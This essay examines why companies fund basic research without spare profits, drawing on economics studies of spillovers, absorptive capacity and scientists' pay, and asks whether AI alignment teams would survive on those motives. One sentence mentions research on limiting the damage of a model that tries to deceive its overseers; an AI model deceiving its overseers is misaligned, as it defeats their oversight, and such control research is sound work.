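# Why companies fund basic research without spare profits, and whether AI alignment teams would survive on those motives

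## Why would a company pay for research that others can use?

Corporate basic research is scientific work that a company pays for with no particular product in mind. Much of it appears in journals and at conferences, where anyone can read it, including competitors. *Back to Basics* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2017) reports that businesses carried out nearly 26% of all basic research in the United States in 2015 and spent more than $22 billion on it. Economists have puzzled over this spending since the late 1950s, because a company that pays for knowledge and then publishes it seems to be helping its rivals.

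The same question applies to AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They employ teams for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, and they publish many of the results. They may fund this work only because they have money to spare, in which case the teams will shrink when the money does. Or the research may bring in enough, directly or indirectly, to cover its cost.

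### Basic research, applied research and development

Official statistics split research and development (R&D) into basic research, applied research, and development. The US National Science Foundation defines basic research as systematic study to gain fuller knowledge of a subject "without specific applications in mind", and applied research as study to meet "a specific, recognized need" (quoted in Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde 2019, another paper called *Back to Basics*). Development turns existing knowledge into a product or process that works well enough to sell or use.

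There is no sharp line between basic and applied research. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Invention*, borrowed the chemist James Conant's picture of a continuous spectrum from pure science to engineering, along which goals become more definite and results easier to predict. In a late essay, OpenMind's *Radical Innovations*, the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg called it "a hopeless quest" to sort research by the motives of the person doing it. For example, Karl Jansky was trying to trace the static on overseas radiotelephone calls when, in 1932, he reported a steady hiss of unknown origin. The hiss came from the stars, and its discovery led to radio astronomy. For a company's budget, it is enough to call research basic if nobody can name the product when the company commits the money.

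### Costly to make, cheap to copy

Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, gave the puzzle its standard form. Nelson published *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* in 1959, and Arrow followed three years later. Nelson based his argument on spillovers, the benefits of one firm's research that go to others who did not pay for it. *Apresentação* (Albuquerque, 2008), an introduction to a Brazilian reprint of the article, reports his conclusion that private firms would invest too little in basic research if it depended on them alone.

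Suppose a project costs $10 million and produces knowledge worth $30 million to the economy as a whole, but the company that paid for it can collect only $8 million of that. Society would gain a net $20 million, but the company would lose $2 million, so it would either skip the project or wait for someone else to do the research and then read the published results. Economists call this waiting free riding, and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for public support of research and development* (1998) includes it as part of the case for government funding.

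Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why the company's share is so small. In a direct sale, the buyer cannot judge what the information is worth until he has it, and by then he has it for nothing. Even a failed sale gives something away, according to the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999), because the would-be buyer learns that a reputable seller thinks the discovery worth offering. If the sale goes through, the customer can copy the information and compete with the seller.

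A company can keep only some of its knowledge secret, because products reveal how they work and employees change jobs. Patents also give only partial protection. Arrow gave the example of a metal found, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. To collect the full value of the discovery, the discoverer would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for that property, the next inventor who hears of the result and tests related metals, and anyone who benefits from what that inventor finds. No workable patent law could track and charge for all of these benefits.

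Companies have the least incentive to pay for basic research because its output is information used in other research, which is the hardest use to charge for or value in advance. Arrow thought such work would probably have commercial value to a firm only if the firm could stop others from using the results, but that kind of secrecy slows invention everywhere. The risk of failure discourages investment further. Insurance against a failed project would weaken the incentive to succeed, so the nearest substitute is a large corporation that runs many small projects and uses the profits from successes to cover the losses from failures.

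Akcigit and colleagues fitted a model of the economy to French firms' research spending between 2000 and 2006. They estimated that firms ignore 68% of basic research's spillovers across industries when deciding how much of it to do. The estimate depends on the model and covers only that kind of spillover. Their data also show how a firm can capture more of the benefit, since firms active in more industries spent a larger share of their research money on basic work. Nelson had expected this, reasoning that a firm with a broad technological base can use a result whatever direction the research takes. He also described the work of Wallace Carothers, a Du Pont chemist whose research on long-chain molecules began with no practical aim and led to nylon. Du Pont had expected almost any breakthrough in a new field of chemistry to have some value to a chemical company.

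Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, stood by most of his 1959 argument but gave up two assumptions. He had assumed that nobody could patent the findings of basic research, but by 2006 American law allowed patents on a good deal of science. He had also half accepted that basic researchers take little interest in practical uses, until his study of the transistor changed his mind. Both corrections make a company's spending on basic research less odd than it looked in 1959, though neither removes the spillovers.

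### The spare-profits answer

One explanation is that companies fund research from spare profits, so the research need not earn anything. Investors need a certain return to keep their money in a business, which economists call the normal return. Earnings above it are excess profits, and they usually come from market power, such as a patent, a legal monopoly or a scale that newcomers cannot match. Spare profits are the part of the excess that managers can spend without showing a return. Managers who like prestige or science may spend some of it on a laboratory. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, is the obvious example.

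Shareholders want the money too. *The Private Sector's Role in the Scientific Enterprise*, a US congressional report, points out that those used to regular dividends may not give them up for risky research. So the explanation works only if the company has a strong market position and its shareholders are too weak to insist on dividends.

Arrow also argued that a monopoly gains less from a large cost-cutting invention than an independent inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. Suppose the invention would raise a monopoly's yearly profit from $100 million to $130 million. The monopoly gains only the extra $30 million a year, while the independent inventor can collect royalties equal to the full $130 million. Market power therefore provides cash for research but weakens one of the reasons to do it. However, Arrow left copying out of this comparison, and he granted that a monopolist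 may keep more of an invention's value than a firm with many competitors. So a company that lost its market power might lose both its spare cash and some of its ability to profit from its own discoveries.

The historical evidence does not show how much corporate research depended on spare cash. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018) report in *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* that research fell from 28% of American corporate R&D in 1985 to under 20% in 2015. They attribute the decline mainly to universities and start-ups, which gave large companies an attractive outside source of inventions. By that explanation, the big laboratories could have shrunk even if profits had held up.

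### What "without excess profits" means

A company without excess profits earns just enough to cover its costs and pay investors a normal return. It can be financially healthy and still do research. Its costs include past research and failed projects. If it runs ten projects at $10 million each and only one succeeds, that product has to bring in $100 million above its production cost, plus a normal return on the money, for the company to break even. The product's margin will look large, but the company as a whole will earn no excess profit. Arrow made the related point that an incentive to invent can exist even in perfectly competitive product markets, provided the inventor can charge a suitable royalty.

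Young companies can also fund research from their investors' capital before they make a profit. According to the congressional report, risky research may be a newcomer's only way into a competitive market. While the capital lasts, managers can have nearly as much freedom as they would with spare profits. But investors expect a return, so managers can only postpone the question of what the research earns.

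### The decision rule

Rosenberg (1990), in *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, looked for reasons that would hold for a profit-seeking firm. AcaWiki's summary gives the main ones. Basic research is a very long-term investment, so firms that can plan far ahead do more of it. Some basic discoveries happen by accident during applied work. Taking part in a scientific community may be the best way for a firm to keep up with it, and research can signal competence where the government is the only buyer. Rosenberg also allowed that people inside a firm may have different aims from their employer, which leaves some room for the spare-profits explanation.

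Later economists added to the list. In terms of what the company itself gains, the motives come to this:

- *U*, use: the research improves the company's own products or processes.
- *L*, learning: people who do science themselves may be better at finding and applying discoveries from outside, an ability known as absorptive capacity.
- *H*, hiring: scientists who care about research and publication may be easier to recruit and keep, or may accept lower pay.
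- *O*, options: the company becomes able, but not obliged, to act on a result that may matter later.
- *R*, reputation: published work may win over customers and regulators, and may persuade investors that the company is worth backing.
- *S*, subsidy: tax relief, government money or contributions from other companies pay part of the bill.

A company without spare profits funds the research only if

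*U + L + H + O + R + S ≥ C*

where *C* is the full cost, including a normal return on the capital that the work ties up. A company with spare profits can fall short of *C* and go ahead anyway.

Each gain is an expected value, and *U* is net of any business that the company loses when rivals use its findings. Each gain is counted only once, so if researchers accept lower pay, the saving belongs in either *H* or a lower *C*. The rule applies to each addition to a team as well as to the whole team, because the first ten researchers may well cover their cost even if the next ninety do not.

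Arora, Belenzon and Sheer have the best evidence on which term is largest. They followed 4,736 listed American companies from 1980 to 2006 and checked whose patents cited the companies' scientific papers. Companies went on to publish more when their own patents cited their papers, and less when close competitors' patents did. It took about four external citations to offset the effect of one internal citation on later publishing. If companies did research mainly for reputation, outside citations should have encouraged it, since they show that the work is making an impression. Arora and colleagues conclude that learning, hiring and signalling cannot be the principal reasons for corporate research. These could still be secondary reasons, and patent citations are a crude measure of use. But if *U* is normally the largest term, research with no foreseeable use inside the company has a weak case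 for funding from the start.

### Alignment research and four tests of survival

The distinction matters for AI companies because alignment research includes both kinds of work. Product alignment work improves a model due for release soon, for example by training it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, or helps decide whether it is ready. Long-horizon alignment research addresses problems that researchers expect in later, more capable systems, such as how people could check the work of a machine that outperforms them. It has no near-term use in a product, although one of its methods may turn out to be useful sooner than planned. Jansky's case was the reverse, since his work on a practical problem led to basic science. If long-horizon research prevents harm, most of the people who benefit will be neither customers nor shareholders.

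A team can keep its name after losing its purpose, so it makes sense to judge its survival by four things: staff, computing, freedom to choose problems, and the right to publish. The team needs enough experienced people to follow a line of work for years, and enough time on expensive chips to run experiments on large models. Freedom to choose problems is harder to observe. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2005), in *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation*, treat it as the main difference between universities and companies. A university commits itself to letting scientists follow their own interests, while a company gives that up in exchange for focus. But Nelson's survey of industrial laboratories found that managers generally supervised research more loosely when they sought greater technical advances. Publication puts the team's interests in the most direct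 conflict with *U*, because rivals can use what the team publishes.

Product alignment work can continue with only staff and computing, but long-horizon research needs all four, because much of its value depends on researchers elsewhere checking it and building on it.

Suppose a hypothetical team has 100 researchers who cost $1 million each a year and uses another $100 million a year of computing, so *C* is $200 million a year. If the team does only long-horizon work, *U* is close to zero, and the other five gains must total $200 million a year to cover the cost. If they total only $60 million, a company without excess profits might cut the team to the size at which the last researcher still covers the cost of employing them, or move most of the staff to product work, where *U* is larger, rather than close the team.

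## Does in-house research help a firm use other people's discoveries?

A company may need to do some research of its own before it can use anyone else's, because a scientific paper may mean little to people who have never worked on its subject. This is the learning motive, *L* in the decision rule. Nelson and Arrow, by contrast, treated a published discovery as something any firm could pick up at little cost. If they were right, a company could save money by leaving research to others.

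Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, modeled this motive and tested the model on American manufacturers. They accepted that copying usually costs much less than inventing, but argued that this holds mainly for firms that have already spent years on research in the same field, so the full cost of copying includes that earlier research.

### The Cohen and Levinthal model

The model describes an industry of similar firms that compete with one another. For any one of them,

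*z = M + γ(θS + T)*

where:

- *z* is the useful knowledge that the firm gains.
- *M* is its own spending on R&D.
- *S* is its rivals' combined spending on R&D.
- *θ* (theta) is the share of rivals' research that becomes public, from 0 if they keep everything to themselves to 1 if everything gets out.
- *T* is public knowledge from outside the industry, for example from universities, government laboratories and suppliers.
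- *γ* (gamma) is the firm's absorptive capacity, here the fraction of all this outside knowledge that it can understand and use.

Absorptive capacity rises with the firm's own R&D, although each extra dollar adds less than the one before. How much it rises depends on the difficulty of learning, written *β* (beta). *β* is high if outside knowledge is complex, advances quickly, builds on earlier findings or has little to do with the firm's immediate needs. When *β* is high, a firm absorbs less for any given R&D budget, but extra research improves its absorption by more.

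For example, suppose $1 million of research produces one unit of knowledge. A firm and its four rivals each spend $10 million, half of all research becomes public, and universities and other outsiders supply 60 units. The pool of outside knowledge is then 0.5 × 40 + 60 = 80 units. If the firm can absorb half of it, the firm's new knowledge, *z*, is 10 + 0.5 × 80 = 50 units. Four fifths of that comes from other people's work, but the firm would also lose much of this outside knowledge if it closed its laboratory.

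Now suppose another $1 million of research would raise the fraction absorbed from 50% to 52.5%. It would produce one unit directly and two more through better absorption (2.5% of 80), so most of the return would come from learning.

### Why spillovers can raise research spending

In the model, a firm's profit rises with its own knowledge and falls when its rivals learn something. The firm spends more on research until the last dollar brings in just a dollar. Spillovers raise the return on that dollar by giving the firm more to absorb, but lower it by giving rivals more of what the firm finds.

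Suppose the share of research that becomes public rises from half to three quarters throughout the industry. The pool grows to 90 units, so an extra $1 million of research now brings the firm 3.25 units instead of 3. But its four rivals, which also absorb half of what becomes public, together gain 1.5 units from that research instead of 1. If a unit of its own knowledge is worth $400,000 to the firm, the result depends on how much it loses when a rival gains a unit:

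| Firm's loss per unit gained by a rival | Return on an extra $1 million if half of research becomes public | Return if three quarters becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1.10 million | $1.15 million |
| $200,000 | $1.00 million | $1.00 million |
| $300,000 | $0.90 million | $0.85 million |

In the top row, greater spillovers make research more profitable, so the firm does more of it. In the bottom row they have the traditional effect. Leaving aside diminishing returns to knowledge, spillovers encourage research if

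*(percentage rise in γ from 1% more research) > (loss from a unit of a rival's knowledge) ÷ (gain from a unit of one's own)*

In the example, the left side is 0.5 because 10% more research raises absorption by 5%, so the break-even loss is half of $400,000, or $200,000. The left side tends to be larger where learning is hard, and the right side is smaller where each rival's progress does less damage. Cohen and Levinthal expected less damage in industries with many firms or price-sensitive customers.

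More university science gives a firm a reason to get better at using outside research, but ready-made results can also replace some of the firm's own work. Aghion and Jaravel point out in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that the gap between private and social benefit remains even where spillovers encourage research, so companies may still do less of it than would be best for society.

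### Evidence from American manufacturers

Cohen and Levinthal combined R&D and sales figures for 1,719 business units of 318 American firms, averaged over 1975 to 1977, with a survey of laboratory managers. The managers rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant various sciences were to their industry and how well patents, secrecy and head starts protected its inventions.

They could not observe absorptive capacity, so they tested one of its consequences. If firms do research in order to learn, useful outside knowledge should lead them to do more R&D when that knowledge is harder to absorb. They assumed that basic science is harder for a firm to use than applied science because the people who produce it don't have the firm's needs in mind. Units that did any R&D spent an average of 2.3% of sales on it. For each extra point of relevance managers gave a basic science, units spent an additional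 0.13% of sales on R&D, while for each point they gave an applied science, units spent about 0.05% of sales less. Units also spent more on R&D where managers thought universities were an important source of knowledge, and less where they relied on equipment suppliers.

Computer science was an exception. The survey classed the field as applied, but R&D was higher where computer science was more relevant, as with the basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal argued that the field moved so fast that firms had to do more research to keep up.

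The results on spillovers gave less support to the learning motive. On average, firms spent more on R&D where they could protect their inventions better, so spillovers reduced R&D. But when Cohen and Levinthal examined four groups of industries separately, they found that firms in two of them, chemicals and electrical equipment (which includes semiconductors), spent more where inventions were harder to protect. They did not consider this a direct test of the model. The figures also cover all R&D, most of which is product development, so they are better evidence that learning affects R&D budgets than that it would lead firms to fund basic research.

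### Drug companies and their academic co-authors

Cockburn and Henderson (1998), in *Absorptive Capacity, Coauthoring Behavior, and the Organization of Research in Drug Discovery*, came closer to basic research by measuring how often scientists at drug companies wrote papers with publicly funded researchers. Companies with more of these connections were better at discovering drugs, and they were also organised differently, with internal rewards for publishing. The 1997 version, *Public-Private Interaction and the Productivity of Pharmaceutical Research*, measured performance as important patents per research dollar. Cockburn and Henderson also concluded there, from the histories of 21 significant drugs and interviews with managers and scientists, that companies must do substantial basic research in-house to stay close to academic science.

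Their work suggests that publishing also helps a company learn from outside research. In Cohen and Levinthal's equation, a secret laboratory learns as well as an open one, but academics have little reason to work with a company whose scientists cannot publish. However, the link between co-authorship and drug discovery is a correlation. A company with excellent scientists might attract academic partners and find more drugs even if the partnerships contributed nothing.

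Drug companies had a lot of outside research to absorb. Cockburn and Henderson (2001), in *Publicly Funded Science and the Productivity of the Pharmaceutical Industry*, estimated that public spending on biomedical science may return as much as 30% a year through its effect on private R&D alone. But a company's return on its own basic research could be much lower.

### When rivals use the company's research

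The other half of the model is the loss a firm suffers when competitors learn from its research. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) studies this loss using 800,000 publications by listed American firms from 1980 to 2015 and the patents that cite them. As in their 2017 study, firms produced more research when their own inventions used it, and less when their rivals' inventions did.

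This trade-off worsened over the period. Patents of both kinds became more likely to cite corporate science, but citations in rivals' patents grew faster. Arora and colleagues suggest this may help explain why companies moved money from research to development.

Shvadron (2025), in *Bread Upon the Waters*, found that firms benefit when the wider scientific community, as distinct from their competitors, builds on their papers. The follow-up work contributes to the firms' inventions and gives managers an outside check on which of their research programmes deserve more money.

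### A test with federal research budgets

If companies do research in order to learn from universities, an increase in useful university science should affect the companies' own research. But a promising new technology can attract universities and companies at the same time, so their research may grow together without either influencing the other.

Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, dealt with this by looking for changes in university science that had political causes. Congressional subcommittees draft the spending plans for federal agencies. Research budgets tended to be larger when the majority party had only a narrow lead on the relevant subcommittee, and when the subcommittee had more Democrats. Neither should depend on which technologies are promising, so Arora and colleagues used the make-up of the subcommittees to predict each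 agency's research budget.

They then worked out which companies each budget would affect. A company that publishes mainly in chemistry, for example, is more exposed to agencies that fund chemistry. They linked university patents to companies in a similar way, using the kinds of technology that each company patents. For PhD graduates, they compared the text of dissertations with that of company patents and traced the federal funding of the students' advisers. The sample covered 3,372 listed American companies from 1986 to 2015.

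The results differed between people, inventions and papers. A 10% increase in PhD graduates in relevant subjects raised a company's patents by an estimated 3.3% and its own scientific publications by about 1.3%. A 10% increase in relevant university patents reduced the company's patents by about 2.4% and its publications by about 1.5%. More university papers had no clear effect on either. Arora and colleagues also give much larger figures, such as a 53% rise in patents when the number of relevant graduates increases by one standard deviation, but that increase is larger than the average company's entire exposure to such graduates.

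Their explanation is that established companies can make only limited use of abstract ideas. An idea becomes useful to them when somebody turns it into an invention, or when they hire someone who understands it. Trained people make research cheaper, so companies do more of it. University inventions can replace a company's own, which reduces its need for research, and start-ups may use them to compete with it. The companies' market value fell when relevant university patents increased, which suggests that the competition mattered more than the new inventions. Freeman News' *Research Notes* (2026) reported that *Management Science* had accepted the study. The retitled version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, again concludes that university science affects companies mainly through PhD graduates and patents.

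These findings weaken the learning motive without ruling it out. In Cohen and Levinthal's model, more public knowledge gives a firm more reason to do research in order to learn, but it also replaces some of the firm's own work, and the two effects can cancel out. But if firms had been learning from the additional papers, they should have invented more, and patents did not rise. The life sciences were a partial exception because public knowledge somewhat encouraged companies' research there, so Cockburn and Henderson's drug companies may be a poor guide to other industries. Companies at the technological frontier, the group most like the leading AI companies, also gained more than others from PhD graduates and cut back their research less in response to university inventions.

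In-house research may be valuable partly because it helps a company use discoveries sooner. Arora, Belenzon and Dionisi found in *First-mover advantage and the private value of public science* (2023) that companies earn little on average from using public science, especially in crowded fields, because competitors can use it too. The first company to use a discovery earns more, partly because it can obtain broader patents. According to *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025), corporate laboratories appeared when American universities were behind the world frontier, so it is unlikely that their original purpose was to absorb American university science.

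Some of *L* in the decision rule therefore belongs in *H*. If a company learns mostly by hiring people who already know the science, the benefit depends on its ability to attract them, and it should not count that benefit twice.

### What an AI company needs to absorb

Useful alignment research comes from rival companies, universities and non-profits. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. Companies later used versions of it to make chatbots follow instructions. In 2023 a Stanford group published a simpler way to train on such judgements. The non-profit Redwood Research has studied how to limit the damage a model could do even if it were trying to deceive its overseers.

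A company can absorb much of the product alignment work without a separate research team. The engineers who train its models already have the background to try a published method and see whether it helps, so *β* is low in the economic model. Long-horizon alignment research is harder to judge, because its findings often come from small models or artificial situations and may not hold for the company's largest system. To find out, the company needs people who know the research well enough to repeat it, and enough computing power to do so on its own models. Rivals' unpublished findings are even harder to obtain, and the company may get them only when rivals' employees change jobs.

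In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) argue that relying on a single "gatekeeper", an employee who follows outside research and explains it to colleagues, works badly when a field is changing quickly, because nobody knows in advance which part of the company will need a result. The colleagues also need some background to understand the explanations. Hiring an expert when the need arises is only a partial substitute for in-house knowledge, since newcomers take time to learn how the company's own technology works.

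If outside alignment research falls into eight areas, and each needs three specialists so that they can check one another and cover for departures, the company needs 24 people. Both the eight and the three are guesses. At the example team's rate of $1 million each in pay and $1 million in computing, these specialists would cost $48 million a year, about a quarter of the team's $200 million budget. AI tools that can read papers and repeat their experiments should lower the total, while faster progress outside would raise it.

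The company would also have to gain at least $48 million a year from what these people learned from outside research. This is easiest to imagine if they spot problems that other laboratories have already found in similar models, or keep the company from repeating failed experiments. Learning has commercial value only if the company uses it, so the company gains nothing from understanding a finding about distant risks that it would never act on.

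A firm that funded alignment research to learn from outside work might keep a core of specialists and some of their computing, but they would spend much of their time testing and adapting other people's results. They would pursue original, long-term questions mainly to maintain their expertise. They would probably keep some right to publish, because working with academics would require it. They would find it harder to justify working on problems that nobody outside the firm was studying, since there would be few outside results to learn from.

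Cutting even this core could be hard to reverse. Cohen and Levinthal describe a "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field finds it increasingly expensive to return. That is a reason to keep some specialists through a bad year. But a company that has already dismissed its specialists may see no reason to replace them, because nobody is left to tell managers what they are missing.

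### Helping rivals become safer

Cohen and Levinthal assumed that a firm always loses when its rivals learn something. That assumption fits an alignment method that makes a chatbot more helpful, because a rival can use it to win customers. It fits less well if the method prevents serious accidents. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American regulators tightened the rules for every reactor operator. If an accident at one AI company would bring similar restrictions on all of them, each has a reason to want its rivals to be safe. In the model, a firm could then gain from what its rivals learn, and spillovers would no longer be a reason to do less research.

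Suppose a serious accident at a rival would cost a company $5 billion in delayed products and lost sales. Publishing a safety method that cut the yearly chance of such an accident from 2% to 1.5% would be worth $25 million a year to the company. If the method also improved rivals' products enough to take $10 million a year of the company's business, it should still publish. If it would lose $40 million a year, it should keep the method secret. Long-horizon research will usually be worth publishing, because its results do little for anyone's current products.

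Two things reduce the benefit. First, a rival's accident might send some of its customers to companies with a better reputation, which would offset part of the $5 billion. Second, a rival with no alignment specialists of its own may lack the absorptive capacity to become much safer by using the published method.

The shared backlash also gives a company more reason to publish research than to pay for it. If the method costs $50 million a year to develop, a company that gains $25 million from it does not recover the cost, even if it loses no business to rivals. Four companies each gaining $25 million would together gain $100 million, twice the cost, but each would be better off if one of the others paid.

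## Do scientists accept lower pay in return for freedom to publish?

A company that learns mainly by hiring scientists has to compete for them with universities and other companies. Besides money, it can offer them the freedom to choose research problems and publish the results. If scientists will accept less pay in return, the lower salaries offset part of the cost of the research. This is the hiring motive, *H* in the decision rule.

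A compensating differential is a difference in pay that offsets a job's advantages or drawbacks. Night work often pays more than similar daytime work because most people would rather sleep, and an attractive job can pay less because more people want it. If a biologist would accept $75,000 a year from a company that lets her publish but would want $100,000 from one that doesn't, she is willing to give up $25,000 a year for the right to publish.

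### Why a plain comparison of wages misleads

Comparing wages at open and secretive companies can hide this discount, because the best scientists tend to get more money and more freedom. Suppose an outstanding biologist could earn $120,000 at a secretive company but takes $90,000 at an open one, while an average biologist earns $90,000 at the secretive company. Their salaries are equal, so the freedom to publish seems not to lower pay, even though the outstanding biologist has given up a quarter of what she could have earned.

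Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing different offers to the same person. In 1998 and 1999 he surveyed 107 biologists with PhDs who were looking for permanent jobs, most of them finishing temporary research posts. They had 223 job offers between them. After dropping jobs outside research and people with only one offer, Stern had 66 biologists with 166 offers. The 123 offers for which he had salaries averaged about $62,000.

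| Comparison | Salary where scientists may publish, relative to where they may not |
|---|---|
| All offers, ignoring who received them | 3% higher |
| Offers to the same person | 27% lower |
| Same person, allowing for type of employer, bonus, stock options and promotion prospects | 18% lower |
| Same person, non-academic jobs only | 14% lower |

Stern puts the average discount at 25%. He reads differences in logarithms as percentages, which slightly overstates the larger discounts. The 3% in the first row is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

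Other kinds of freedom followed the same pattern. Of 53 biologists who ranked their offers by freedom to choose projects, only 16 put the best-paid offer first. Offers that let people continue their existing research also paid less, although that difference became uncertain once Stern accounted for the type of employer.

The sample is small, and only about 9% of the offers barred publishing, so the discount for permission to publish depends on roughly ten offers. The 14% figure is most relevant to companies, because university jobs have other attractions, but it is only marginally significant. The 2004 journal version of *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* again found lower wages at science-oriented employers, including non-academic ones.

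### A taste for science or a ticket of admission

A company may let its scientists publish because they enjoy taking part in science, or because it wants early access to outside discoveries. Stern calls the first a "taste" for science and, following Rosenberg, the second a "ticket of admission". They have opposite effects on pay. A taste for science lowers it. A ticket of admission can raise it, because scientists who make the company more productive can bargain for a share of the gain. In Stern's model,

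*change in pay = (scientist's share × gain in productivity) − value of the freedom to the scientist*

Suppose a scientist values the freedom to publish at $25,000 a year, has outside contacts worth $30,000 a year to the company, and can bargain for a third of that $30,000. Pay then falls by $15,000 ($25,000 less $10,000). The company gains $30,000 from learning (*L*) and $15,000 from cheaper hiring (*H*), less the cost of conferences and of reviewing papers before release.

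Earlier work by Henderson and Cockburn found that drug companies which encouraged publishing were about 40% more productive in research. Stern calculated that if such companies pay 20% less, and salaries are two thirds of research spending, they can employ nearly 15% more scientists of equal ability for the same money. More than a third of their apparent advantage could therefore come from cheaper labour rather than from better access to outside science.

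### What scientists would want for giving up publishing

An average discount can hide large differences between people. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for jobs. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of extra pay. But among those most likely to go into industrial research, over a third would give it up without any extra pay.

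Sauermann and Roach's *The Price of Silence* reports an earlier survey that asked 1,400 life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial jobs that differed only in opportunities to publish. Some seemed to regard publishing as a burden, so a company that wants secrecy may not have to pay extra to hire people who don't mind it.

A company that forbids publishing may end up with weaker scientists. Those who believed themselves most able, or who trained at leading institutions, wanted more money to give up publishing. They also expected higher pay in any job. Sauermann and Roach (2011) write in the working paper *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists* that able scientists cost no less than others if they may publish, but more if they may not. So a company that allows publishing pays its scientists less than it would have to pay the same people if it forbade publishing,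 though its pay bill may still be higher than a secretive rival's.

These surveys measure what people say they would accept, while Stern recorded actual offers. Respondents can say that no salary would make them give up publishing without having to turn down real money. The answers from the large group who would give it up for no extra pay are more convincing, because these respondents had no obvious reason to understate their interest. Their answers also fit with other evidence. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that PhD students who prefer industry have a weaker taste for science and care more about salary and access to resources.

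How long a company saves on pay also depends on why its scientists publish. Someone who wants to advance science may accept lower pay for a whole career, but someone who publishes to attract other employers will later ask for a raise or leave. AI researchers have good reason to publish to attract employers. According to 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese account of the hiring race, the usual pay for ordinary AI researchers in China is 2 to 3 million yuan a year, and employers set it based on a researcher's main publications and project experience.

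Differences between people also explain much of the pay gap between universities and companies. Balsmeier and Pellens (2016), in *How much does it cost to be a scientist?*, found that the gap shrank from 28% to 13% once they accounted for personal characteristics and for who chooses each career. The remaining 13% reflects more than the freedom to publish, since university jobs differ from company jobs in many other ways.

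### What the example team would save

If $1 million a year is what each of the example team's 100 researchers would cost without the right to publish, a 25% discount saves $25 million a year, an eighth of the team's $200 million budget. The saving is smaller if some of the researchers don't value publishing:

| Researchers who value publishing | Saving at a 25% discount | Saving at a 14% discount |
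|---|---|---|
| All 100 | $25 million | $14 million |
| 65 | $16 million | $9 million |
| 50 | $12.5 million | $7 million |
| 25 | $6 million | $3.5 million |

The second row roughly matches Sauermann and Roach's finding that over a third of likely industrial researchers would give up publishing without asking for more pay. Even these figures assume that the company can set each person's pay by how much they value publishing. If it has a single pay scale and needs all 100 people, a pay cut will drive away those who don't value publishing. It could keep the whole discount by hiring only people who do, if it can find enough of them.

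The discount also applies only to pay, so the company would still have to find $100 million for computing even if the researchers worked for nothing. The hiring motive alone therefore cannot justify the team's budget, unless the team also makes it cheaper to hire people elsewhere in the company.

### Pay and publishing at AI companies

Stern's biologists chose between job offers with salaries of around $62,000. 钟 (2026) reports in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* that senior researchers at Google DeepMind usually earn $500,000 to $2 million a year, and that stock compensation at OpenAI averages about $1.5 million. Meta denied 2025 reports that it had offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million. A quarter of such pay is a lot to give up for the freedom to publish, so the percentages from 1999 may not apply to AI researchers.

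宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, argues that companies base the highest pay on what they would lose if a rival hired the researcher, and can keep bidding only while cash flow and financing allow. If so, AI researchers' pay includes some of their employers' excess profits, or money from investors who expect such profits, and it would fall if companies expected only a normal return. Halving pay would cut the example team's cost to $150 million, but the saving from a 25% pay discount would also halve, to $12.5 million. That saving would still cover only a small part of the cost of alignment research.

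Some companies have become less open. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers and could hold back strategically important work on generative AI for six months. Alignment researchers may also want to warn the public about what they see at work. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that DeepMind staff in London object to contract terms that stop them criticising the company. Google replied that it has changed the contracts of new hires and does not apply the restriction to former employees (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind*, 2026).

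If researchers valued openness highly, these limits should have made Google lose staff or pay more. Google has lost prominent people, but there is little sign that publication rules were the reason. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the structure of proteins, left for Anthropic in June 2026. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, left in August 2026 to found a company with three colleagues. *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026) quotes the inertia of large organisations as the reason for Dean's departure, which has more to do with freedom to choose problems than with publishing.

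The Chinese company DeepSeek is a better test because it offers both freedoms. It publishes its models and methods, sets no performance targets, and gives researchers about half the day to explore their own ideas. Several leading researchers left anyway, some reportedly for far higher pay. The report on its V4 model lists nearly 300 authors and marks ten core researchers among them as having left. Most of the authors stayed, so freedom may have helped keep them, but DeepSeek also uses stock options to retain people.

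High pay doesn't guarantee that researchers will stay, either. According to figures 宁 reports, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. In the same data, Anthropic's researchers have a median tenure of 0.8 years, but that is weak evidence about retention because most employees at a fast-growing company are recent arrivals.

### Mission as part of the pay

Many alignment researchers care less about a publication record than about whether AI turns out well. A company they trust to take the danger seriously might be able to hire them for lower pay even if it published nothing. It might also attract engineers who will never do alignment research.

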